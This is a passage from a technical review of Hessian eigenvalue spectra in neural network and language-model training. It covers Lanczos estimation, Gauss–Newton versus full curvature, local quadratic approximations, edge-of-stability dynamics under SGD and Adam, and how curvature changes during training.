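Lanczos quadrature estimates the spectrum from such products. It starts with a unit vector, multiplies it by H, removes the components along all earlier vectors, rescales to length 1 and repeats. After m products, H restricted to the span of these vectors is an m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal. Each eigenvalue of this small matrix represents one eigenvalue of H or a group of them. The squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector gives the group's weight, the squared overlap between the group's eigenvectors and the starting vector. A random starting vector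 gives every eigenvalue the same weight on average, so the result approximates the density of eigenvalues. If the starting vector is the gradient, the weights show how the squared gradient is distributed over the spectrum.

The running example has only two distinct eigenvalues, 50 and 0.05, so Lanczos recovers both exactly with two matrix-vector products. The weight it assigns to 50 would average 0.001 but vary by about 45% between random starts, because only ten eigenvectors contribute to it. Lanczos therefore estimates the location of coinciding spikes more reliably than their number.

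As a rule of thumb, m products resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 products, enough to resolve eigenvalues less than a millionth of the largest. Rounding errors spoil the simplest version of the method after about 100 products, so they stored every earlier vector, which took about 750 gigabytes per checkpoint, spread over 16 GPUs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied Lanczos to open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. According to Meterez and colleagues, work at that scale has used only about 10 to 20 products. By the same rule, that resolves eigenvalues only down to 1/100 to 1/400 of the largest, which leaves out most of the tail.

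### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the remainder

Let f be the vector of network outputs for one example, J the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, and ℓ the loss as a function of f. Differentiating twice gives H = G + R, where

- G = average over examples of Jᵀ (∂²ℓ/∂f²) J
- R = average over examples of Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ.

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues when ℓ is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The remainder R comes from the curvature of the network. It vanishes if the network is linear in its parameters or if the loss on every example has zero slope with respect to the outputs. In linear regression R is zero, so G and H are equal in the theory from earlier sections.

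Papyan measured both parts in the VGG11 image classifier. The outliers came from G, while most of the bulk came from R. The spectrum of R was almost symmetric about zero, with tails that followed a power law rather than any classical law of random matrix theory. R was never negligible compared with G and was sometimes larger. This conflicts with the argument of Sagun and colleagues that H should be close to G near the end of training. Replacing H by G therefore preserves the outliers but can change the bulk a great deal.

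### The measured spectrum

Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. The relevant curvature for Adam is therefore that of P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors. Meterez and colleagues measured the spectra of G and H with and without this rescaling, which they call preconditioning.

With batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum divided into a head of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a tail. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which converts the network's internal vectors into a score for each possible next token. A language model is a classifier with one class per token, so this agrees with the older finding that image classifiers have about as many outlier eigenvalues as classes, though those classifiers had about ten outliers rather than thousands.

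After the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The exponent α was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, and neither batch size nor preconditioning changed it much. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curves between ranks 100,000 and 10 million matched after rescaling by a constant. The spectra also changed little over the second half of training.

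This tail is very different from a bulk of equal eigenvalues. Suppose a single power law with exponent 0.96 described all 168 million eigenvalues, including those of the embedding layers. The largest eigenvalue would then hold about 3% of the trace, the ten largest 11% and the 8,192 largest 40%. Each tenfold range of ranks would contribute a similar amount, so there would be no natural boundary between spikes and bulk. The largest eigenvalue's share would tend to zero as the number of parameters grew, but so slowly that it would still be about 2% in a model a thousand times larger. A theorem that assumes vanishing trace shares would therefore apply in the limit but be inaccurate at any practical size. For such a spectrum, putting the measured eigenvalues into the formulas is safer than choosing a limiting density and a number of spikes.

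With batches of 1,024, the head disappeared from the preconditioned spectrum. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam can rescale away the unembedding layer's curvature when the gradients contain little noise, because that layer's eigenvectors lie close to the parameter axes. With small batches, Adam removes only part of this curvature. The large-batch spectrum had a few extreme outliers, both positive and negative, whose eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. The largest negative eigenvalues were about as large in magnitude as the largest positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate. The gradients for these neurons are usually zero, so Adam divides by very small numbers, which inflates the preconditioned curvature.

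### How the remaining loss is distributed

On a quadratic, the excess loss in mode i is gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient's component along the i-th eigenvector. Theorists often assume that gᵢ²/λᵢ ∝ i^(−β) and call β the source exponent. If β exceeds 1, the total excess loss stays finite however many modes there are, and most of it is in a few leading modes. The loss then falls as a power of time, with an exponent that depends on α and β, as SGD reduces the loss in modes with progressively smaller eigenvalues.

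Meterez and colleagues started Lanczos from the gradient and, in the part of the tail they could resolve, found β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss–Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the preconditioned Hessian. With β below 1, the sum grows with the number of modes and most of the remaining loss lies in the far tail. If α = 0.96 and β = 0.15 held over the whole spectrum, the 8,192 largest eigenvalues would account for about three quarters of the squared gradient but only 0.02% of the excess loss, a more extreme mismatch than the one in the running example.

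A low β also changes the predicted loss curve. The part of the loss due to the starting point eventually falls exponentially, as in a finite-dimensional problem, instead of following a power law indefinitely. If one averages the parameters, the part due to noise falls as 1/T, where T is the number of training tokens. Meterez and colleagues fitted L* + A·T^(−γ) to their tuned runs and found γ close to 1 in nearly all of them. This is consistent with a loss dominated by noise, but the exponent is less certain because the fit also had to estimate the limit L*.

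The measured exponents conflict with common theory partly because they come from trained checkpoints, whereas the usual assumption concerns the error at the start of training. Training reduces the error in large-eigenvalue modes first, which flattens the distribution and lowers β. The measured values are the right starting point for a quadratic expanded at the same checkpoint, but they do not rule out a higher β at initialisation.

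### Gradient noise and curvature

The Volterra equation assumes that minibatch noise has a covariance proportional to the Hessian. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives the same relation, up to constant factors, for kernel regression, which is linear regression on transformed inputs. Neither derivation covers a network whose features change during training.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured the noise covariance C and the Hessian H in image classifiers and expressed C in the basis of H's eigenvectors. If C were proportional to H, its off-diagonal entries in this basis would all be zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the noise along pairs of the top 100 eigenvectors had an average correlation of 0.066. Rotating C at random raised the average to about 0.2. C and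 H therefore have similar but not identical eigenvectors.

Within each fully connected layer, the noise variance along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to λ^γ, which differs from the rule in the theory. The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy. Under assumptions suited to late training, Zhang and colleagues prove that γ lies between 1 and 2 whenever such a power law holds.

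The proposed explanation starts from the Hessian of a single example, which usually has one dominant eigenvalue κ with eigenvector u. The full Hessian is then roughly the average of κuuᵀ, while the noise covariance is proportional to the average of κ²uuᵀ. If κ is unrelated to the direction of u, the two averages are proportional and γ = 1. With cross-entropy, examples with a large κ tend to have u aligned with the top eigenvectors of the full Hessian. These examples get extra weight in the noise covariance because κ is squared there, so the noise grows faster than the curvature.

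At small step sizes, each mode's excess loss late in training is proportional to its noise variance. If γ is 1.5 instead of 1 in the running example and the total noise variance stays the same, the average total excess loss therefore does not change. But the ten spikes' share of that loss rises from 50% to 97%, and the variation between runs rises from 22% to 43%. Assuming γ = 1 for a classifier trained with cross-entropy can thus give a reasonable average loss but underestimate gradient alignment and the variation between runs.

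Evidence for language models is more limited. In a 120-million-parameter model, *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compares the leading directions of the gradient with those of the Hessian, separately for each weight matrix. One set of the gradient's singular vectors covers the top Hessian directions well, and the other covers them less well. This comparison omits curvature that links different weight matrices. Granziol and Juarev found that approximations without these links can have errors as large as the Hessian itself, even in medium-sized language models.

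### Whether the top eigenvectors stay fixed

A quadratic's Hessian has fixed eigenvectors as well as fixed eigenvalues. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that the top Hessian eigenvectors of a classifier span nearly the same subspace from early in training. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that comparing nearby checkpoints can give this impression simply because a small enough step size barely changes the parameters, and so barely changes the subspace. If the overlap between consecutive steps is 0.9999 and each step turns the subspace in a new random direction, the overlap with the original falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps.

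They therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance that the parameters have moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

They computed this for three small ten-class image classifiers, each trained four times with plain SGD. In a two-layer fully connected network and a two-layer convolutional network, the span of the top nine eigenvectors (one fewer than the number of classes) was stable by this measure. Spans of 5, 10, 15 or 20 eigenvectors were not, although most of them also overlapped heavily between consecutive checkpoints. This nine-dimensional subspace nearly coincided with the top subspace of the gradient noise covariance, and with the span of the ten classes' average gradients after subtracting the overall gradient.

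The results differed for a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics. Its top subspace was unstable, although consecutive overlaps were close to 1, and its spectrum had no clear gap between outliers and bulk. The class gradients overlapped with the top Hessian subspace by only about 0.6. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that, under gradient flow, the span of the class gradients moves slowly if the curvature outside it is small. A clear gap therefore makes a fixed set of spikes more plausible, but even small architectural changes can remove the gap.

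Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were stable over the second half of training, but this does not settle the question for language models, because eigenvectors can rotate while the eigenvalues stay the same. Running a local quadratic over a long window is a more direct test.

### Running the local quadratic

Meterez and colleagues continued training from each checkpoint for another 10% of the tokens, but on an approximate loss. They kept Adam's state, the step-size schedule and the parameter averaging from the original run. They then put the resulting parameters into the real network and measured its loss on held-out text.

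They tried two approximations. The first replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint but keeps the cross-entropy loss, which turns training into logistic regression with many classes. The second also replaces the cross-entropy with a quadratic whose Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The table gives the percentage of the full training budget over which each approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%.

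| Checkpoint | Batch 1, linear network | Batch 1, quadratic | Batch 64, linear network | Batch 64, quadratic | Batch 1,024, linear network | Batch 1,024, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
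| 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The largest possible entry is 10. The paper describes these percentages as starting points, but the original run has no training left after 100%, so they may mark the end of each window instead.

Early in training, the quadratic fails almost immediately. Late in training, it often stays accurate for most of the window, which is hundreds of steps with the largest batches and hundreds of thousands with a batch of one. Comparing the quadratic with the linear approximation of the network helps locate the error. The linear approximation fails when the network's features change. The quadratic also fails then, as well as when the curvature of the cross-entropy changes with the model's predictions. Both fail at the early checkpoints, so changing features are enough to make the quadratic inaccurate there.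 At checkpoints from about 50% to 80%, the linear approximation usually stays accurate noticeably longer, so much of the quadratic's error there comes from treating the curvature of the loss function as constant.

The good results depended on the step-size schedule. When Meterez and colleagues kept the step size constant after warm-up and averaged the parameters, the quadratic followed the real loss very poorly. They suspect that the approximation failed because these runs stayed close to the edge of stability. The cosine schedule probably explains part of the late agreement, because its shrinking steps keep the parameters close to the checkpoint, where a Taylor expansion is most accurate.

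This experiment tests the quadratic approximation, but not the high-dimensional formulas for its loss. Meterez and colleagues ran Adam on the quadratic with real batches of text, so they did not need to assume Gaussian inputs or noise proportional to the Hessian, or to use a Volterra equation. They tested only one architecture, model size and optimiser, and they measured the gradient and curvature again at each checkpoint where they expanded the loss. One quadratic fixed at the start would not have predicted the whole run.

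Using the Gauss–Newton matrix is also essential, because a full second-order expansion would use H, whose negative eigenvalues make the quadratic loss fall without limit. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai and colleagues (October 2026) ran such expansions in language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. The expansions diverged at any step size, although the real training runs remained stable.

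After warm-up, the most negative curvature in their models was usually less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature, but still large enough to make the quadratic diverge. With plain gradient descent at a step size of 2/λ_max, an eigenvalue of −λ_max/10 multiplies the error by 1.2 at each step, or by about 9,000 in 50 steps. Cai and colleagues call this combination of small negative curvature and divergence the edge of convexity.

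Meterez and colleagues reported much larger negative eigenvalues, possibly because their data differed. Cai and colleagues removed text with rare tokens before measuring curvature, because Adam's tiny divisors for those tokens distort the top of the spectrum. They also found that the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues were almost perpendicular across batches at the same checkpoint, whereas the top positive eigenvector hardly varied. A single batch therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the largest spike but exaggerates the negative curvature.

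### Probing stability

To find out how close training was to the stability limit, Meterez and colleagues expanded the loss around the averaged parameters and froze Adam's divisors, which leaves SGD with a fixed rescaling of each parameter. They ran this algorithm on the Gauss–Newton quadratic for 10% of the training tokens, or until it diverged. They multiplied the step size and the batch size by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, giving a 5 × 5 grid, and used ten random orders of the data for each combination. (A batch of one cannot shrink, so that grid was 5 × 3.)

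The stable region on this grid has a diagonal boundary when minibatch noise limits stability, because stability then depends on η/B. If curvature sets the limit instead, only η matters and the boundary is flat.

The boundary was diagonal for models trained with batches of 1 and 64, and flat for the model trained with batches of 1,024. Some models were unstable at their own step size, but all were stable at half of it. Meterez and colleagues conclude that most of training happens within a factor of two of the edge of stability, with noise setting the limit at small batch sizes and curvature at large ones. The grid spacing is a factor of two, so the edge cannot be located more precisely than that. With a constant step size, the large-batch model was close to both limits. In a few cases, halving both step size and batch size made a stable run unstable, which suggests that training was Lyapunov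 stable but not mean-square stable.

These results required removing outliers, because a single rare token can move the parameters very far when Adam's divisors are frozen. If a token does not appear for a long time, Adam's running average of squared gradients for its parameters decays almost to zero. When the token returns, ordinary Adam updates the average before dividing by its square root, so the ratio of the new gradient to its divisor cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β₂), where β₂ is the fraction of the average kept at each step. This limit is about 4.5 for β₂ = 0.95, but it does not apply to frozen divisors. Meterez and colleagues therefore discarded the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature. Otherwise, nearly every combination diverged after a single spike.

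The filter is reasonable because the spikes come largely from freezing Adam's divisors. But with the filter, the grid describes the stability of a slightly milder problem. A noise kernel norm computed from unfiltered data with frozen divisors could wrongly predict divergence almost everywhere.

### Conflicting results at small batch sizes

Cai and colleagues studied more models and reached a different conclusion about small batches. They cancelled the negative curvature by adding a quadratic penalty just strong enough to raise the lowest eigenvalue to zero. From each checkpoint, they simulated training on this modified quadratic at several step sizes and recorded the smallest step size at which the parameters moved extremely far. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if this critical step size was within 10% of the one actually used in training.

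With batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, the smallest model was at the edge of stability for most of training. With batches of 256, no tested step size caused divergence after the early phase. An earlier workshop version of *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, which used models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, also reported that training is not at the edge below a certain batch size.

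| | Meterez and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One size, 150 million parameters | Four sizes, 43 million to 787 million |
| Curvature | Gauss–Newton matrix | Hessian plus a penalty |
| What they varied | Step size and batch size | Step size |
| Length of each probe | 10% of the training tokens | 25 or 50 steps |
| Data removed | 1% of sequences, by curvature | 5.7% of sequences, by rare or repeated tokens |
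| Small batches | At the edge set by noise | Stable at every tested step size |
| Large batches | At the edge set by curvature | At the edge |

The length of the probes may explain the disagreement. Meterez and colleagues argue that 50 steps with small batches cover too little text for an instability to appear. The running example supports this. When the step size is 20% above the exact limit, the average loss with a batch of one takes about 7,400 steps to grow by a factor of e. It rises by less than 1% in 50 steps, so a 50-step probe would miss this instability, which is caused by noise. With a batch of 256, curvature causes the instability, and the average loss nearly doubles at every step, so the probe would catch it.

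If this explanation is right, the batch size at which Cai and colleagues began to see the edge is roughly where curvature, rather than noise, starts to set the limit. That would fit their finding that this batch size had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size across five text datasets. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose final loss was within 0.3% of the best. However, five datasets are few, and the two quantities could be related for other reasons.

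The explanation has not been tested on Cai and colleagues' models. Their October version still uses short probes, and its theorem on the accuracy of an idealised probe has an error term that shrinks only as one over the number of steps. The two groups also used different curvature matrices and different filters, and either difference could shift the limit. Repeating Cai and colleagues' probes for a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed number of steps would settle most of the question. The evidence for a stochastic edge at small batch sizes comes from a single model size and is, for now, weaker than the evidence for an edge at large batch sizes.

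Even with large batches, training is not always at the edge. In the three larger models, 54 of 90 checkpoints from runs with relatively small peak step sizes met the 10% criterion. Cutting the step size during training moved the model away from the edge, and after a large enough cut it did not return. Runs with a very large peak step size went well past the limit. At the largest peak tested, the critical step size was on average about a tenth of the step size in use. These runs ended with a higher loss than better-tuned runs, but the networks kept training at step sizes for which the quadratic would have diverged within a few dozen steps.

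## Allowing the curvature to change during training

The Hessian of a fixed quadratic is constant, so training cannot change its eigenvalues, create outliers or rotate its eigenvectors. Training also cannot produce new features, because the derivatives of a linear model's output with respect to its parameters never change. All of these changes occur in networks, and even small models reproduce much of this behavior.

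### Falling curvature in a two-parameter network

The smallest linear network with a hidden layer has one input and one hidden unit. If the input is 1, the output is f = uv, where u and v are the two weights. With a target of zero, the loss is ½f², and the only non-zero eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix is λ = u² + v². One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities as follows:

- f ← f (1 − ηλ + η²f²)
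- λ ← λ + ηf² (ηλ − 4).

Without the terms in f², λ would stay constant and f would follow the usual rule for a quadratic. The table compares the results with and without these terms for η = 1, starting from f = 0.1 and a curvature of λ = 3, which is above the stability limit of 2/η = 2.

| Step | Curvature λ of the network | Loss of the network | Loss on a quadratic with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
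| 0 | 3.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 0.244 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 0.415 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.058 | 5.12 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 20.5 |

At first the network diverges, as the quadratic does. But the growing output lowers the curvature, and once λ is below 2 the output shrinks again. Researchers call this a catapult. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, in larger networks, a large step size can first lower the curvature, which then rises back to 2/η.

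The two-parameter network cannot reproduce that rise in curvature. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, point out that the network's curvature falls whenever ηλ is below 4, so every run that converges ends with lower curvature than it started with.

### Progressive sharpening

Under full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size η, the top Hessian eigenvalue of a network tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues documented this rise in 2021 and named it progressive sharpening. The eigenvalue then hovers near 2/η, at the edge of stability, while the loss oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. In one run from *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), the top eigenvalue of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02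 reached the threshold of 100 after about 2,200 steps and stayed close to it.

More recent work shows that the rise is common but not universal. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten variants of SGD and momentum, using batches of 4,096 and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They multiplied each step size by the factor by which the optimiser's momentum enlarges a steady gradient. At the same corrected step size, all ten optimisers reached almost the same final curvature until training reached the edge. The final curvature was below its initial value at small step sizes, above it at medium ones, and inversely proportional to the step size at large ones. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same three regimes, with differently shaped curves.

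Every run lasted 200,000 steps, so those with tiny step sizes also made less progress. When Lee and Lee plotted curvature against step size times number of steps, the curves for small step sizes nearly coincided, first falling and later rising. Progressive sharpening therefore seems to be a property of the network and its data, and the optimiser mainly determines where it stops.

A change to one coefficient is enough to make the two-parameter network sharpen. Rotating its parameters turns uv into ½(b² − a²). Agarwala and colleagues replaced this output with

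f = ½(b² − εa²),

where ε is small and the target is still zero. Suppose that a is large and b is small, so f is negative. Gradient descent then increases b, and b² makes up nearly all of the curvature. If the curvature exceeds 2/η, the output oscillates, which slowly shrinks a and with it the curvature at the nearest minimum. For small enough ε, Agarwala and colleagues prove that there is a range of starting points and step sizes for which the final curvature is at most 2/η and within a constant times ε of it. More precisely, they find that η times the final curvature tends to 2 − ε/2. At ε = 0.005, that is about 0.1% below the edge.

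Curvature can also rise through the loss function alone. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain starting points, the top eigenvalue increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η, while each hidden unit stays active on the same examples. The eigenvalue increases because the predictions move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss has the most curvature.

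### How training settles at the edge

Damian and colleagues add the cubic term of the Taylor expansion to explain why a network need not diverge when its curvature exceeds 2/η. The simplest loss with the required term is

L(x, y) = ½(2/η + y) x² − αy.

Here x is the displacement along the top eigenvector, and 2/η + y is the curvature in that direction. The last term makes gradient descent increase the curvature, at a rate set by α > 0. This is only a local model, since the loss would otherwise decrease forever as y grows. Gradient descent gives

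- x ← −(1 + ηy) x
- y ← y + η(α − x²/2).

While x is small, the curvature rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x changes sign at each step and grows. When x² exceeds 2α, the cubic term ½yx² outweighs the sharpening and the curvature falls. It keeps falling until it is below 2/η and x has shrunk again, and then the cycle restarts.

With η = 0.02, α = 1 and a starting displacement of 0.014 at the edge, the curvature rises from 100 to about 103 in roughly 150 steps. The oscillation then becomes large enough to push the curvature back down to about 97, with x peaking at nearly 5. On a quadratic with a constant curvature of 103, the error would instead grow more than 6,000-fold every 150 steps.

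For a general loss, the second equation has βx²/2 in place of x²/2, where β is the squared length of the gradient of the top eigenvalue. Damian and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the top eigenvalue at or below 2/η. Progress continues in directions where the weights don't oscillate and moving doesn't change the curvature. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) adds that the constraint affects some training examples more than others.

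The proof requires progressive sharpening along the path and allows only one eigenvalue near the edge. In the running example, all ten spikes would reach the edge together, which the theorem does not cover. Self-stabilisation also does not explain why the curvature rises.

### Minibatch noise and the edge

With SGD, the top eigenvalue usually settles below 2/η, and the gap widens as the batch shrinks. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive this by adding gradient noise to the equation for x. The average curvature stops changing when the average of x² is 2α/β, whether or not there is noise. If noise supplies part of that oscillation, the curvature has to sit below 2/η so that x would shrink without it. Balancing the two effects gives a gap of

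ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. It should therefore be inversely proportional to the batch size.

In tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which 2/η = 200, the top eigenvalue of a fully connected network settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap from the full-batch value shrank in proportion to the batch size to the power −1.27, somewhat faster than predicted.

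The formula predicts the trend better than the size of the gap. Liao and colleagues found that the absolute prediction depends heavily on how one measures α. They also treat σ² as constant, which leaves out the feedback from loss to noise that creates the stochastic edge.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η under SGD. They found one in batch sharpness, which uses the gradient g and Hessian H of each minibatch:

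batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²].

When batch sharpness equals 2/η, to second order an SGD step leaves the loss on its own batch unchanged on average. In a fully connected network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for a range of batch sizes and step sizes. In high-dimensional linear regression with small batches, batch sharpness is close to trace/B, so keeping it below 2/η amounts to the trace rule. This connects the CIFAR-10 result to the theory of minibatch noise on a quadratic.

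A quantity can settle at 2/η even if curvature has not adapted. For example, replacing H in the numerator with the full-data Hessian and the denominator with the squared full-data gradient gives a ratio that settles near 2/η on a fixed quadratic too, because SGD fluctuates around the minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two cases by suddenly increasing the step size or reducing the batch size. Oscillations caused by noise alone grow and then settle again, but if curvature limits training, the parameters jump away and the loss spikes.

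### The quadratic regression model

The two-parameter examples belong to a larger family in which the output, rather than the loss, is quadratic in the parameters. Squaring the prediction errors then gives a loss of degree four. Let z be the vector of prediction errors on the training examples, J the Jacobian (the matrix of output derivatives) and Q the array of second derivatives of the outputs, which stays constant. If g is the minibatch gradient, one step of SGD is exactly

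- z ← z − ηJg + ½η² Q(g, g)
- J ← J − ηQ(g, ·).

Setting Q to zero gives linear regression, where the Jacobian J and the Hessian are fixed. Otherwise, the errors change J, which changes how fast the errors shrink. Both the singular values and the singular vectors of J can change, so the curvature can change and the eigenvectors can rotate, and the model allows a simple form of feature learning.

Sharpening in this model does not require the structure of a network. Agarwala and colleagues showed this by filling z, J and Q with independent random numbers and letting the numbers of outputs and parameters grow in proportion. Under gradient flow, the top eigenvalue of JJᵀ initially has zero rate of change on average, but its second time derivative is positive on average and proportional to the variance of the errors, so larger initial errors produce stronger sharpening. With a finite step size,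 the random model also tends to approach the edge of stability.

Agarwala and Pennington used the minibatch version to study conservative sharpening. They proved that, for small batches at a random starting point, minibatch noise increases the first change in each eigenvalue but reduces the acceleration that follows. The reduction is proportional to η³/B and to the cube of the singular value, so it is strongest for the largest eigenvalues. In simulations averaged over 100 random seeds, the top eigenvalue rose faster at first with small batches but levelled off sooner. Giving Q more weight in the directions of the large eigenvalues increased this difference.

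This may explain why small-batch training can reach the stochastic edge without the top eigenvalue reaching 2/η. Noise limits the growth of the top eigenvalue, while the trace can keep growing through the many smaller ones. However, the theorem covers only the first two steps from a random start, with errors that are independent of the Jacobian, and it does not predict where the eigenvalues settle.

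### The noise kernel norm during training

Agarwala and Pennington also measured the noise kernel norm K, which on a quadratic must stay below 1, as networks trained. They first trained a fully connected network on 2,500 MNIST images with squared loss, which let them calculate K exactly. With a batch size of one and a small step size, K stayed well below 1 and the loss fell slowly. At intermediate step sizes, K rose above 1, then fell back and settled below 1. At large step sizes, K stayed above 1 for a long time and the loss again fell slowly.

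After 480 epochs, K was between 0.7 and 0.9 for a wide range of step sizes. The training loss was best when K was about 0.6 to 0.8. With small batches, the top eigenvalue predicted the final loss poorly, even when multiplied by the step size.

A fixed quadratic explains why values of K close to 1 are inefficient: noise then slows every mode, whereas at the full-batch edge only the steepest mode stops converging. But it cannot explain why K comes back down after rising above 1, because K on a fixed quadratic changes only if the step size or batch size does. This decrease happens once, over many steps, unlike the self-stabilisation of gradient descent, which repeats in short cycles.

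The pattern extends to ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, momentum and a decaying step size. Agarwala and Pennington estimated K as the trace of the kernel matrix JJᵀ divided by the number of outputs. The estimate stayed of order 1 when they varied the initial step size by a factor of 100. The runs with the lowest test errors had a median estimate between 0.4 and 0.8. With cross-entropy on ImageNet, a similar estimate captured some of the behaviour but was less accurate.

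### An exact limit with changing curvature

Nobody has an exact high-dimensional theory of SGD with changing curvature for practical networks, but *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* provides one for a simple case. A diagonal linear network predicts with the inner product of an input and the vector whose entries are uᵢvᵢ. If the input coordinates are independent with variances τᵢ, the population loss is

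(1/2d) Σᵢ τᵢ (uᵢvᵢ − wᵢ)²,

where the wᵢ are the target coefficients. This is a sum of d copies of the two-parameter network, each with its own target. Every example involves all the coordinates, so minibatch noise couples them. The trace of the Hessian is proportional to Σᵢ τᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) and changes during training.

For streaming SGD, *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that the loss and the scaled trace both approach deterministic curves as d grows. Over any fixed multiple of d steps, the largest gap between either quantity and its curve is at most of order d^(−ε) for some ε > 0, with probability tending to 1. The limit requires a partial differential equation, rather than the one equation per mode that is enough on a quadratic, because each coordinate's change depends on the current values of its two weights.

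In the paper's simulations, the scaled trace approached its predicted curve as the dimension rose. At larger step sizes, the loss rose sharply in some runs while the curvature dropped, as in the catapult table. For large step sizes, homogenised SGD also predicted the loss after 20d steps better than an older approximation that assumes small steps.

The assumptions are strict. The inputs are Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, whose top eigenvalue stays bounded and whose trace is proportional to d. The parameters must also stay bounded during training, which the paper proves only for small steps in a special case with equal variances and equal target coefficients. Simulations suggest that a modified version of homogenised SGD works for other covariance matrices, but the deterministic equations no longer close. The theorem also describes averages over coordinates, so it covers the total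 curvature but not a single outlier with a vanishing share of the trace.

### Outliers that appear with learning

In classifiers, outliers often reflect structure already in the data. Training can also create an outlier by changing each example's weight in the Hessian. Montanari and Wang (*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026) calculate when this happens in a two-layer network trained by full-batch gradient descent, with n examples in d dimensions and n/d held fixed.

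They assume that the target depends on only a few directions in the input. Some of these are easy to find because the average gradient has a component along them. Others are hard to find because that component vanishes. For example, if the target is the square of the input's component along one direction, reversing that direction doesn't change the target, so positive and negative contributions to the average gradient cancel. They prove that any fixed number of gradient steps leaves the parameters almost orthogonal to the hard directions as d grows.

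The Hessian can still be used to detect these directions when n/d is above a critical value. Training then creates an isolated negative eigenvalue below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a fixed overlap with the hard directions. Below the critical value, no eigenvector has such an overlap. This threshold resembles the one for outliers of a sample covariance matrix, but the weights on the examples in the Hessian depend on parameters already fitted to the same data. The proof handles this dependence, which the earlier classifier theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues avoided by assuming fresh data.

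For the squared target and a single hidden unit, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. The prediction matched the success rate of gradient descent in 60 runs at each of several dimensions up to 4,000. The best known spectral methods need only 0.5 examples per dimension, so gradient descent from a random start is far from optimal here.

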